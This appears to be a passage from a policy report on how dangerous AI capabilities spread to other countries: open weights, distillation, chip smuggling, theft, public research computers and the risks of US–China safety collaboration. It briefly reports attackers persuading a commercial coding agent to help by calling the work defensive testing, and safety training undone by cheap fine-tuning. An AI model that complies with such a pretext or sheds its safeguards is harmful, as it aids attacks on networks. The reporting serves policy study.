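The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is more open to foreigners than any of these computing programmes, because it took applications from anywhere in the world. It offered grants of up to £1 million, as well as credits for cloud computing from a commercial provider. The credits let the institute support an experiment in Toronto or Singapore without giving anyone there an account on Isambard-AI, though the provider's terms and American export law still apply.

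Under the British arrangement, an applicant can also get the money and the computing from one source. An American group that wins time on NAIRR has to pay its researchers from another grant, which may have different rules on foreign partners. The British arrangement is simpler for international work but gives the government less direct control over the machines, since the institute sees what its grant holders report and the cloud company holds the records of what they ran.

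The closest American equivalent is the credits OpenAI offers for safety research through NAIRR. They give access to models rather than chips, and NAIRR's rules limit them to people working through US-based organisations.

### How a computing centre can check its users

Computing centres first check users' identity. ACCESS requires an email address from the institution where the user claims to work and rejects personal accounts. It no longer admits retired or self-employed people, which shuts out independent safety researchers even if they are American. Anyone a project leader adds to a NAIRR project must also complete a form attesting to their eligibility, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC). An institutional address is fairly good evidence of one affiliation, but it does not reveal a second employer or stop an eligible user from running jobs for somebody else.

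The next check is the project review, which is more thorough for larger requests. The smallest ACCESS projects need only an abstract, while a panel of experts discusses the largest. Applicants for NAIRR's start-up projects, which last up to three months, fill in an online form and get an answer within two weeks. In both programmes, the published criteria include whether the method is sound, the team is capable and the machine is suitable. None of the criteria covers whether the work could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, though reviewers may notice such a danger.

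Once a project begins, the software that assigns jobs to the centre's chips logs which account submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Other tools measure how busy the chips were and how much memory the job used. Staff can use these figures to count a project's operations and to spot projects that use far more computing than their proposals described.

It is hard to tell a project's purpose from these records. One group might fine-tune an open model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, while another fine-tunes the same model to stop refusing. Both would run the same program on the same chips for the same length of time, and only the training examples would differ. Staff could open the files, but this would intrude on confidential work and require the expertise to interpret them. The centre also can't track what happens to a model once the user downloads it. Progress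 reports and published papers help the centre understand honest projects, but they describe only what the researchers choose to include.

### What an allocation can buy

Computing totals are easier to check than purposes, so it is tempting to judge the danger of an allocation by its size. The withdrawn US control on model weights used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the maximum on the British entry route comes to:

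10,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

This is about 7,000 times below the threshold. Nobody could train a leading model from scratch with it.

Even an entire machine would need a long time to reach 10²⁶ operations. The 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI together perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²³ a day, so the machine would take nearly a year and a half using every chip for one job. The five NAIRR systems would take almost six years, if they could work as one computer. JUPITER would take about four months. Solstice, if built as planned, would take less than a month, since its chips are faster than the rate assumed here. Training a leading model in secret on a shared public machine is therefore not a realistic worry, because a project that occupied all of Isambard-AI for even a week would displace every other user.

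The comparison is misleading for fine-tuning, because someone else has already done the original training. In the earlier example, fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about three GPU-hours. An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 3,400 such runs. If the model had a trillion weights and used all of them on every token, each run would take about 42 GPU-hours, and the allocation would still cover about 240. The larger model would need many more chips at once to fit in memory, but a public cluster can supply them.

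Querying takes even less compute. By a simple calculation, the 70-billion-weight model would produce about 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens each in 10,000 GPU-hours. The real number would be lower, but a small fraction of it would be enough to train another model by distillation.

A centre therefore cannot prevent harmful fine-tuning by keeping allocations far below 10²⁶ operations. To prevent even one run on the 70-billion-weight model, it would have to award less than three GPU-hours, which is too little for almost any research on a model of that size.

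## How dangerous AI capabilities reach other countries

Someone who wants to fine-tune a model for harm can do it without a public research computer. Companies rent out chips and models, developers publish weights that anyone can download, and smugglers sell restricted chips in China. Most of the public evidence on these routes is about China, because American officials and analysts have looked hardest there. Much of the testing covers hacking, so the results may not hold for other dangers such as biological weapons.

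### Open weights

The most closely watched open model of 2026 was Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and comes from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published joint test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3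 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

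The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the testers gave the models a way in. But the scores understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with the closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

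Running an open model costs money even though its weights are free. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 trillion bytes, so a user would need 70 H100s just to load it, or fewer with a compressed version. A state or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many. Smaller open models need far less hardware and can be very cheap to use. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

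The same study estimated that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones in general ability by an average of seven months since 2023. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not produce a single complete exploit, which suggests that it had not matched that jump by July.

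Governments have little hope of closing this route. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and American law cannot stop Moonshot from publishing its own model. Safeguards inside the model do not help much either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so closed models are also vulnerable if the developer lets customers fine-tune them.

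American companies would also lose if Chinese developers stopped publishing. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital cites a count in which the share of new adaptations of open models based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent by February 2026. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese weights somewhere. Safety researchers, including AISI's team studying the inner workings of models, also depend on open weights.

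### Distillation

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid the customer's identity, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

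According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The September advisory also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for about three days when the Commerce Department's order of 12 June shut it down, and the department withdrew the order 16 days before Kimi K3 appeared. If the accusation is right, Moonshot collected and used the data within weeks, probably in the last stages of training.

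There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but sources disagree about how much they gain from it. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor.

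Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation might let a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a saving of that size would make up for much of their disadvantage, but probably not all. The evidence for this estimate is thin. In one example, the open model Olmo 3 beat its rivals with a sixth of the training data, but its developers had made other improvements besides distillation.

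Distillation has limits because a student model mostly learns to imitate answers. To reason well across many kinds of problem, it usually also needs a lot of training by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing. Small students lose much of what the teacher can do. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 per cent on a test of advanced science. When DeepSeek distilled it, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 34 per cent.

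A developer who wants only one narrow skill can save far more, and this matters for dangerous capabilities. In a 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. By the arithmetic used earlier, one pass through that many examples would take about 32 GPU-hours, even at a generous 10,000 tokens each.

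Some of this work has military aims. Reuters examined more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (The Citizen, *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*). Some researchers have also studied how to distil models without being detected, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. Papers and patents are good evidence of what researchers tried but not of what the Chinese armed forces use.

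A provider cannot easily block distillation while it sells access to its models. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training, and found them generally insufficient. Queries meant for distillation can also look exactly like ordinary ones. The three agencies nevertheless suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why, which could ruin a safety researcher's experiment.

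Successfully blocking distillation might not achieve much either. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that commentators have oversold the effect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more optimistic about enforcement, arguing in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves.

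Distillation is also common outside China. In July, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a public letter in which they defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction separately. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

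### Chips and rented computing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, and adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. It also estimated sales from the number of dealers inside China and the size of their orders. The two methods gave fairly similar results, but both involve much guesswork. About half of the documented total comes from a single case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI also assumed that authorities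 and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Much less is known about rented computing. Until the remote access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent restricted chips abroad legally, and cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, though the upper figure is a ceiling rather than a likely value. An analyst writing for ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud access, and got a total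 of only 2.7 million. A colleague instead estimated how much computing Chinese AI services need and got 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

China would have much less computing power without foreign chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, all from Huawei's own chips. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with about eight times that computing power into China.

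National figures, which are a better measure than a single site, also show a large gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI's customs analysis found that 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

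The chip controls have probably slowed China's strongest developers, though smuggling and renting have weakened the effect. Better enforcement could still help, because large shipments require money, paperwork and warehouses, which leave traces. The Justice Department broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million of chips in about seven months. But enforcement is much less useful against someone who needs a few dozen chips for a narrow purpose. The November rule on foreign data centres applies only above about 760 H100s, more than ten times the number needed to load Kimi K3.

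Gomes objects more broadly that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to smugglers, offshore providers and private machines, where nobody can monitor it. The growth of smuggling after the controls fits this argument, but it does not show that the controls failed, since smuggled chips cost more and some buyers go without.

### Stolen secrets, published methods and people who move

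A thief who copied a leading model's weights would get all of its abilities without training anything. Toner estimates that the file would be several terabytes, large enough to make theft difficult but not impossible. None of the thefts she lists involved weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding copied Google's chip designs. In 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner does not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breach to a foreign government.

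There may have been more thefts than the known cases, since a skilled thief might leave no sign. RAND found in 2024 that leading developers could improve their security immediately in many areas, but that stopping the most capable attackers would take years of investment. Better security does little to hinder outside researchers unless companies also withdraw their access.

Published methods spread more widely than stolen ones. Using limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024 showed other developers that the idea worked, they followed within months, some using several times less computing power.

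Publication helps leading companies as well as those who are behind, because the leaders also read other people's papers. Nobody has measured the net effect. Governments could hardly stop capabilities from spreading through publication without classifying a large part of computer science, and much of the relevant work comes from companies and foreign universities that are not bound by American grant conditions.

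Methods also spread through people. Toner explains that an AI company's secret about how to train a model may fit in a few sentences, or even one, and that researchers often take such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. Relatively few people have this knowledge. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier development.

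The United States has mostly gained from the movement of Chinese researchers. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay, and suggests pay as one reason. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. This could change, since Yu Xie and colleagues found that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving the United States, although their study covered all of science, not just AI.

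A government can block this route in one direction by refusing visas. But if it drives out researchers who would otherwise have stayed, they take their knowledge abroad and the country loses their future work.

### Misuse of public research computers

None of the cases above traces a dangerous capability to a public research computer. The hackers in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used the company's commercial coding agent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers got the agent to cooperate by telling it the work was defensive security testing. The alleged distillers also used commercial services, and the smugglers dealt in chips for private buyers.

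In the closest documented case, NSF found a group of ineligible users on ACCESS. The House committee did not disclose what the users had run, so the episode is evidence of poor screening but not of a dangerous project.

The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because a computing centre cannot tell a project's purpose from its logs. If someone later uses a fine-tuned model in an attack, investigators may never learn where it was fine-tuned. A centre that does discover misuse also has reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and fear of losing its funding.

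A better reason to think that public computers have contributed little so far is that they have few advanced chips. The H100-class chips in the five NAIRR systems amount to about 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips, and hundreds of projects share them. This argument applies to training leading models, but much less to fine-tuning.

### Whether small leaks matter more than computing time

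Volume may be a poor measure of how much these routes matter. The Bucy report argued in 1976 that know-how is worth more than finished goods, and one sentence from a well-informed colleague could save a developer months of failed experiments. On this view, officials who count GPU-hours may be missing the more important transfers of know-how.

Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two strong models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, that gives this argument some support. According to the analysis, researchers developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. The maximum British entry allocation, 10,000 GPU-hours, provides about 14 times as many operations. An ordinary academic project could therefore produce a method that the largest companies want, and its members could take the idea anywhere.

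But half of the methods may account for much less than half of the improvement. Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important methods are fully effective only at large scale. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu, which can read the same papers as everyone else, still use far more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would not need to run so many experiments if a leaked method were enough.

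The argument is therefore stronger for some capabilities than for others. A country that wants to match the best American models needs enormous computing power, and a leaked method mainly helps it use what it has more efficiently. A group that wants one narrow skill, such as help with breaking into networks, can start from an already-trained open model and so needs few chips. The right training examples or a skilled member may well be harder for it to find.

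The table compares the routes on the evidence available by early December 2026. The judgements in the last two columns are approximate.

| Route | Observed scale | Quality of evidence | Ease of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Hacking ability four to seven months behind closed models, available to anyone with the chips | Good for hacking, from government tests; weaker for other dangers | Very hard, since copies are permanent and leading developers are in China |
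| Distillation | Millions of exchanges; perhaps a several-fold saving in computing | Good on attempts, weak on benefits | Hard while companies sell access |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Fair, with a wide range | Moderate for large shipments, hard for small ones |
| Offshore cloud rental | Between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents | Poor, since providers do not publish figures | Moderate for large customers, hard for small ones |
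| Theft | A few serious cases, none known to involve a leading model's weights | Fair on known cases, poor on the total | Moderate, through better company security |
| Published methods | Widespread, but nobody has measured the total | Fair, mostly from case studies | Very hard, and costly to science |
| Movement of people | Unmeasured for AI secrets; most Chinese researchers who come to America stay | Poor | Hard, and exclusion may send knowledge abroad |
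| Public research computers | An undisclosed number of ineligible ACCESS users; no dangerous project identified among them | Poor | Easy to refuse an account, hard to detect misuse by an eligible user |

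## What international alignment research does and what it could leak

Foreign researchers usually get access to publicly funded computers through joint projects, so the risk of admitting them depends partly on what those projects involve. American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI safety more than relations between their governments would suggest, though most American safety research has no foreign partner.

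### How much the two countries collaborate

The usual measure of collaboration is co-authorship. Bucknall and colleagues used data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory to count the foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers. China overtook Britain as the largest source of these co-authors in 2017 and kept that position. But a large majority of the American papers had only American authors. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it ends before the bans on listed institutions.

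The data group authors by the country where they work. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley counts towards the United States, so the figures understate how much American safety research depends on Chinese researchers.

More recent figures cover all AI research, not just safety. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counted 9,660 papers with American and Chinese authors in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. American and British authors together wrote 3,560. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

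The newest conference data suggest that collaboration between American and Chinese AI laboratories is stagnating more than collapsing. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, came from such collaborations. The year before, 134 of 4,497 did, so the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. Knight also found that 106 Chinese papers used Llama, an open model from the American company Meta that researchers can use without an American co-author.

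Collaboration also lets each country see what the other is doing. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, argue that the United States is losing sight of leading Chinese work because of the general decline in joint research. This argument is stronger now than in 1982, when the Corson panel could assume that the United States was ahead in most fields.

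### Joint experiments and joint statements

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties announce common aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries coordinated when they signed a statement on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release later that year.

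Governments have mostly run joint experiments with their allies. In November 2024 a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but not China, ran a pilot test on a version of Llama. The institutes measured its general knowledge, tendency to make things up and performance in several languages, using software that Britain and Singapore had built. Anyone could download the model and the topics were harmless, so no member had to reveal a secret. The British and American institutes needed much more trust to jointly test models' hacking ability, including that of Kimi K3.

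The best-known joint work by American and Chinese researchers consists of documents. The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It sets priorities for research on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that competitors have reason to share, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

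The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. At a later meeting in Venice they recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems.

Other groups have met for longer. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says it has held unofficial talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University since October 2019. The talks have produced a joint glossary, which is useful because Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that American researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, met scholars at Fudan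 University in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for advanced models. Four months later the Pentagon put Fudan on its Section 1286 list.

The largest collaboration on AI safety is the international report by Bengio and colleagues. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a blog post critical of the American government, notes that China backed the 2026 edition and the United States did not.

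None of these texts required anyone to share a model or a computer. They help researchers agree on what to study, but only an experiment can show whether a safety method works. American and Chinese academics run experiments together for some of their joint papers, though the co-authorship totals do not separate experimental papers from surveys and theory.

### Four risks in four areas of research

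Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could do harm:

1. The research could advance the global frontier, making the strongest AI systems more capable for everyone.
2. It could help the rival relatively more, for example by teaching it something the other country already knew.
3. It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
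4. It could give a partner an opening to do harm, perhaps by hiding a back door in shared software or misusing a shared computer.

They judged these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the chips it runs on. Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting accidents. Infrastructure is the software and computing that researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

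| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

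These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and some of the researchers work for organisations that promote international dialogue, including the Safe AI Forum. They rated verification and protocols as the least risky of the four areas but did not compare the areas' benefits, so the ratings do not show which areas are most valuable.

The list also has no ratings for research central to alignment, including interpretability and methods of training a model to pursue the right goals. Readers therefore cannot use it to decide whether an American and a Chinese group should study deception in models together.

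Shared compute falls under infrastructure, one of the two riskier areas. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals might still build an international research cluster, partly because each could see what the other was doing on it. A rival would find it hard to train a leading model there unnoticed. But a computing centre's records do not show why somebody fine-tuned a model, so monitoring would work much better against large projects than small ones.

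### Why verification and protocols carry less risk

A verification method confirms something the developer already knows. If a country promised not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing, inspectors would need to check how many operations its chips had performed, but would not need to know how the model worked. A tool for counting operations does not make a model more capable.

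Rivals also have a reason to develop such tools together. If American engineers designed a counter alone, Chinese officials might suspect that it collected other information. Joint design lets each side look for tricks, but it also gives each side a chance to add one, such as a hidden flaw that would let a government appear to comply while breaking the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find faults.

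Verification still has risks. Designing a counter that works inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count machines may also learn how the owner protects them. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about. Partners can reduce these risks by agreeing in advance on what they will measure. The Open Skies Treaty did this for aerial surveillance by allowing only approved sensors of limited resolution.

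Protocols carry even less risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, who reports it and how quickly, without discussing how to train a model. They could also set standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products, and a text that everyone can accept may require very little.

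RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a different line, recommending that the United States favour non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, over technical research. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn from China's experience. RAND would therefore be comfortable with most work on protocols but more cautious about verification. I expect the two views to differ little in practice on a simple counter of operations, but a good deal on a device built into a chip.

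### How safety findings make models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that also improves a model's abilities. The developer has the model write several answers to the same question and asks people which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the original model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour:

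quantity to maximise = average score − β × distance from the original model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure works the same way whatever the raters prefer. If they favour refusals to dangerous questions, the model becomes safer, and if they favour clear and correct answers, it becomes more useful. RAND points out that a developer could also use RLHF to teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology. The gain in usefulness can be large. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF that had 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

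In a more recent example, from 2023, OpenAI researchers asked people to mark each step of a model's mathematical working as right or wrong, instead of judging only the final answer. They saw a safety benefit, because the method rewards reasoning that people have approved. It also produced better results. The researchers trained one checking program on the marked steps and another on final answers, and had each pick the best of many attempted solutions. The program trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72 per cent for the other. OpenAI published 800,000 of the marks, which any developer could then use.

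Interpretability research can have similar effects. RAND reports that discoveries about models' internal workings have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These designs were no safer than earlier ones but needed less computing power, which is especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot easily buy advanced chips.

Even a method that only made models more reliable could create new dangers. RAND compares safety methods to seat belts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. An army might put a more reliable model in charge of something important, where its remaining faults could start a crisis.

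These examples show that safety research can spread capabilities, but foreign collaboration was not the cause. OpenAI published its main findings on RLHF and on marking steps, so keeping Chinese co-authors off the projects would not have kept the methods from China. A partner gains more from work that is not yet public, or from practical advice left out of the paper. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods independently eventually, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. This argument is stronger for an unpublished method from a leading company than for a university project that will be online within weeks.

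### What tests of dangerous skills can reveal

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires reliable answers to the test questions. If a question describes a failed laboratory procedure and asks what went wrong, the testers need an expert's diagnosis to mark the model's reply. A few hundred such diagnoses would make a useful guide to avoiding mistakes, which a foreign institute would receive if the test were shared with its answers.

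Tests of an AI's hacking skill can reveal weaknesses in real systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a project to estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure. The researchers might need details of how that infrastructure works, which no government wants to share with a rival.

A developer can also train a model on a test. RAND warns that a set of hacking exercises built to measure a model's skill could help teach it that skill. Even if the developer never trains on the exercises, it can use the scores to see whether its other changes are working.

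The testers' own techniques may be valuable too. To find out the most a model can do, they look for instructions and tools that improve its performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some reasoning models. A similar but newer technique, developed for a secret test, would be worth protecting.

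Partners can avoid much of this risk by choosing other subjects. Testing whether a model makes false or biased statements rarely involves national secrets, and it benefits from researchers who know different languages. If partners need to run a sensitive test, they might use a sealed computing environment that hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the testers. Early trials suggest this is possible, but a government would have to trust the sealed environment as well as its partner.

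### Nuclear locks and test explosions

Supporters of cooperation often cite permissive action links, the nuclear weapon locks whose basic design the United States shared with the Soviet Union. The locks seemed nearly ideal to share because they do not make a bomb more powerful, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them.

According to RAND, American officials declined to share the technology with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. The United States also lacked the record of earlier contacts with Pakistani and Chinese experts that it had with Soviet experts. RAND concludes that talks with Chinese experts now may be worthwhile even if they produce nothing immediately, since they could make cooperation possible in an emergency.

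The comparison with AI is weakest for methods such as RLHF, which improve the system as well as making it safer. Governments also controlled the weapons that the locks went on, whereas companies own most of the AI systems that need safety methods. A government cannot simply order a foreign company to install one. A closer equivalent to the lock would be a narrow safeguard that did nothing to improve the AI's work, such as a reliable way to shut down a group of AI agents.

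The Joint Verification Experiment is a better model for research on verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions and did not ratify the treaty. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The American method estimated the size of the explosion from how quickly the spreading shock wave crushed and shortened a cable buried near the bomb. The treaty took effect in 1990.

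The scientists measured an agreed quantity without learning how the bomb worked. Bucknall and colleagues want AI verification to do the same. But an underground explosion of that size shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run gives no comparable signal outside the data centre. There is also no single number that describes how dangerous a model is. Training compute is the nearest equivalent to kilotons, but checking it could miss a few hours of harmful fine-tuning on an open model.

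An article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, calls for shared research on AI safety and cites another precedent, the work of American and Soviet laboratories on reactor safety and the protection of nuclear material. But much of the best-known work on nuclear material took place in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and when Russia needed American money, so it is weaker evidence of what two confident rivals would do.

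### Which work needs a common computer

Most kinds of joint alignment work don't require partners to use the same computer. The table is my own classification, based on the computing needs described earlier.

| Work | What the partners have to share | Common computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, risk protocols and incident definitions | Drafts and meetings | Not needed |
| New training methods, tried on small models | Code and training examples | Not needed if each group has a few chips |
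| Tests of how a closed model behaves | Questions, answers and accounts with the developer | Not needed |
| Interpretability on a large open model | Code, results and the public weights | Needed if a partner lacks the chips and has to run the model |
| Interpretability on a closed model | Access that only the developer can give | Not useful without the developer's consent |
| Ways to check how chips are used | Hardware that every side can inspect | Usually needed for a realistic trial |
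| Large training runs to see whether a method still works at scale | A large cluster and the resulting weights | Often needed |

The case of a large open model shows why memory often matters more than computing time. Suppose a group wants to record the internal activity of a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights on every token, while it reads 10 million tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, the arithmetic comes to:

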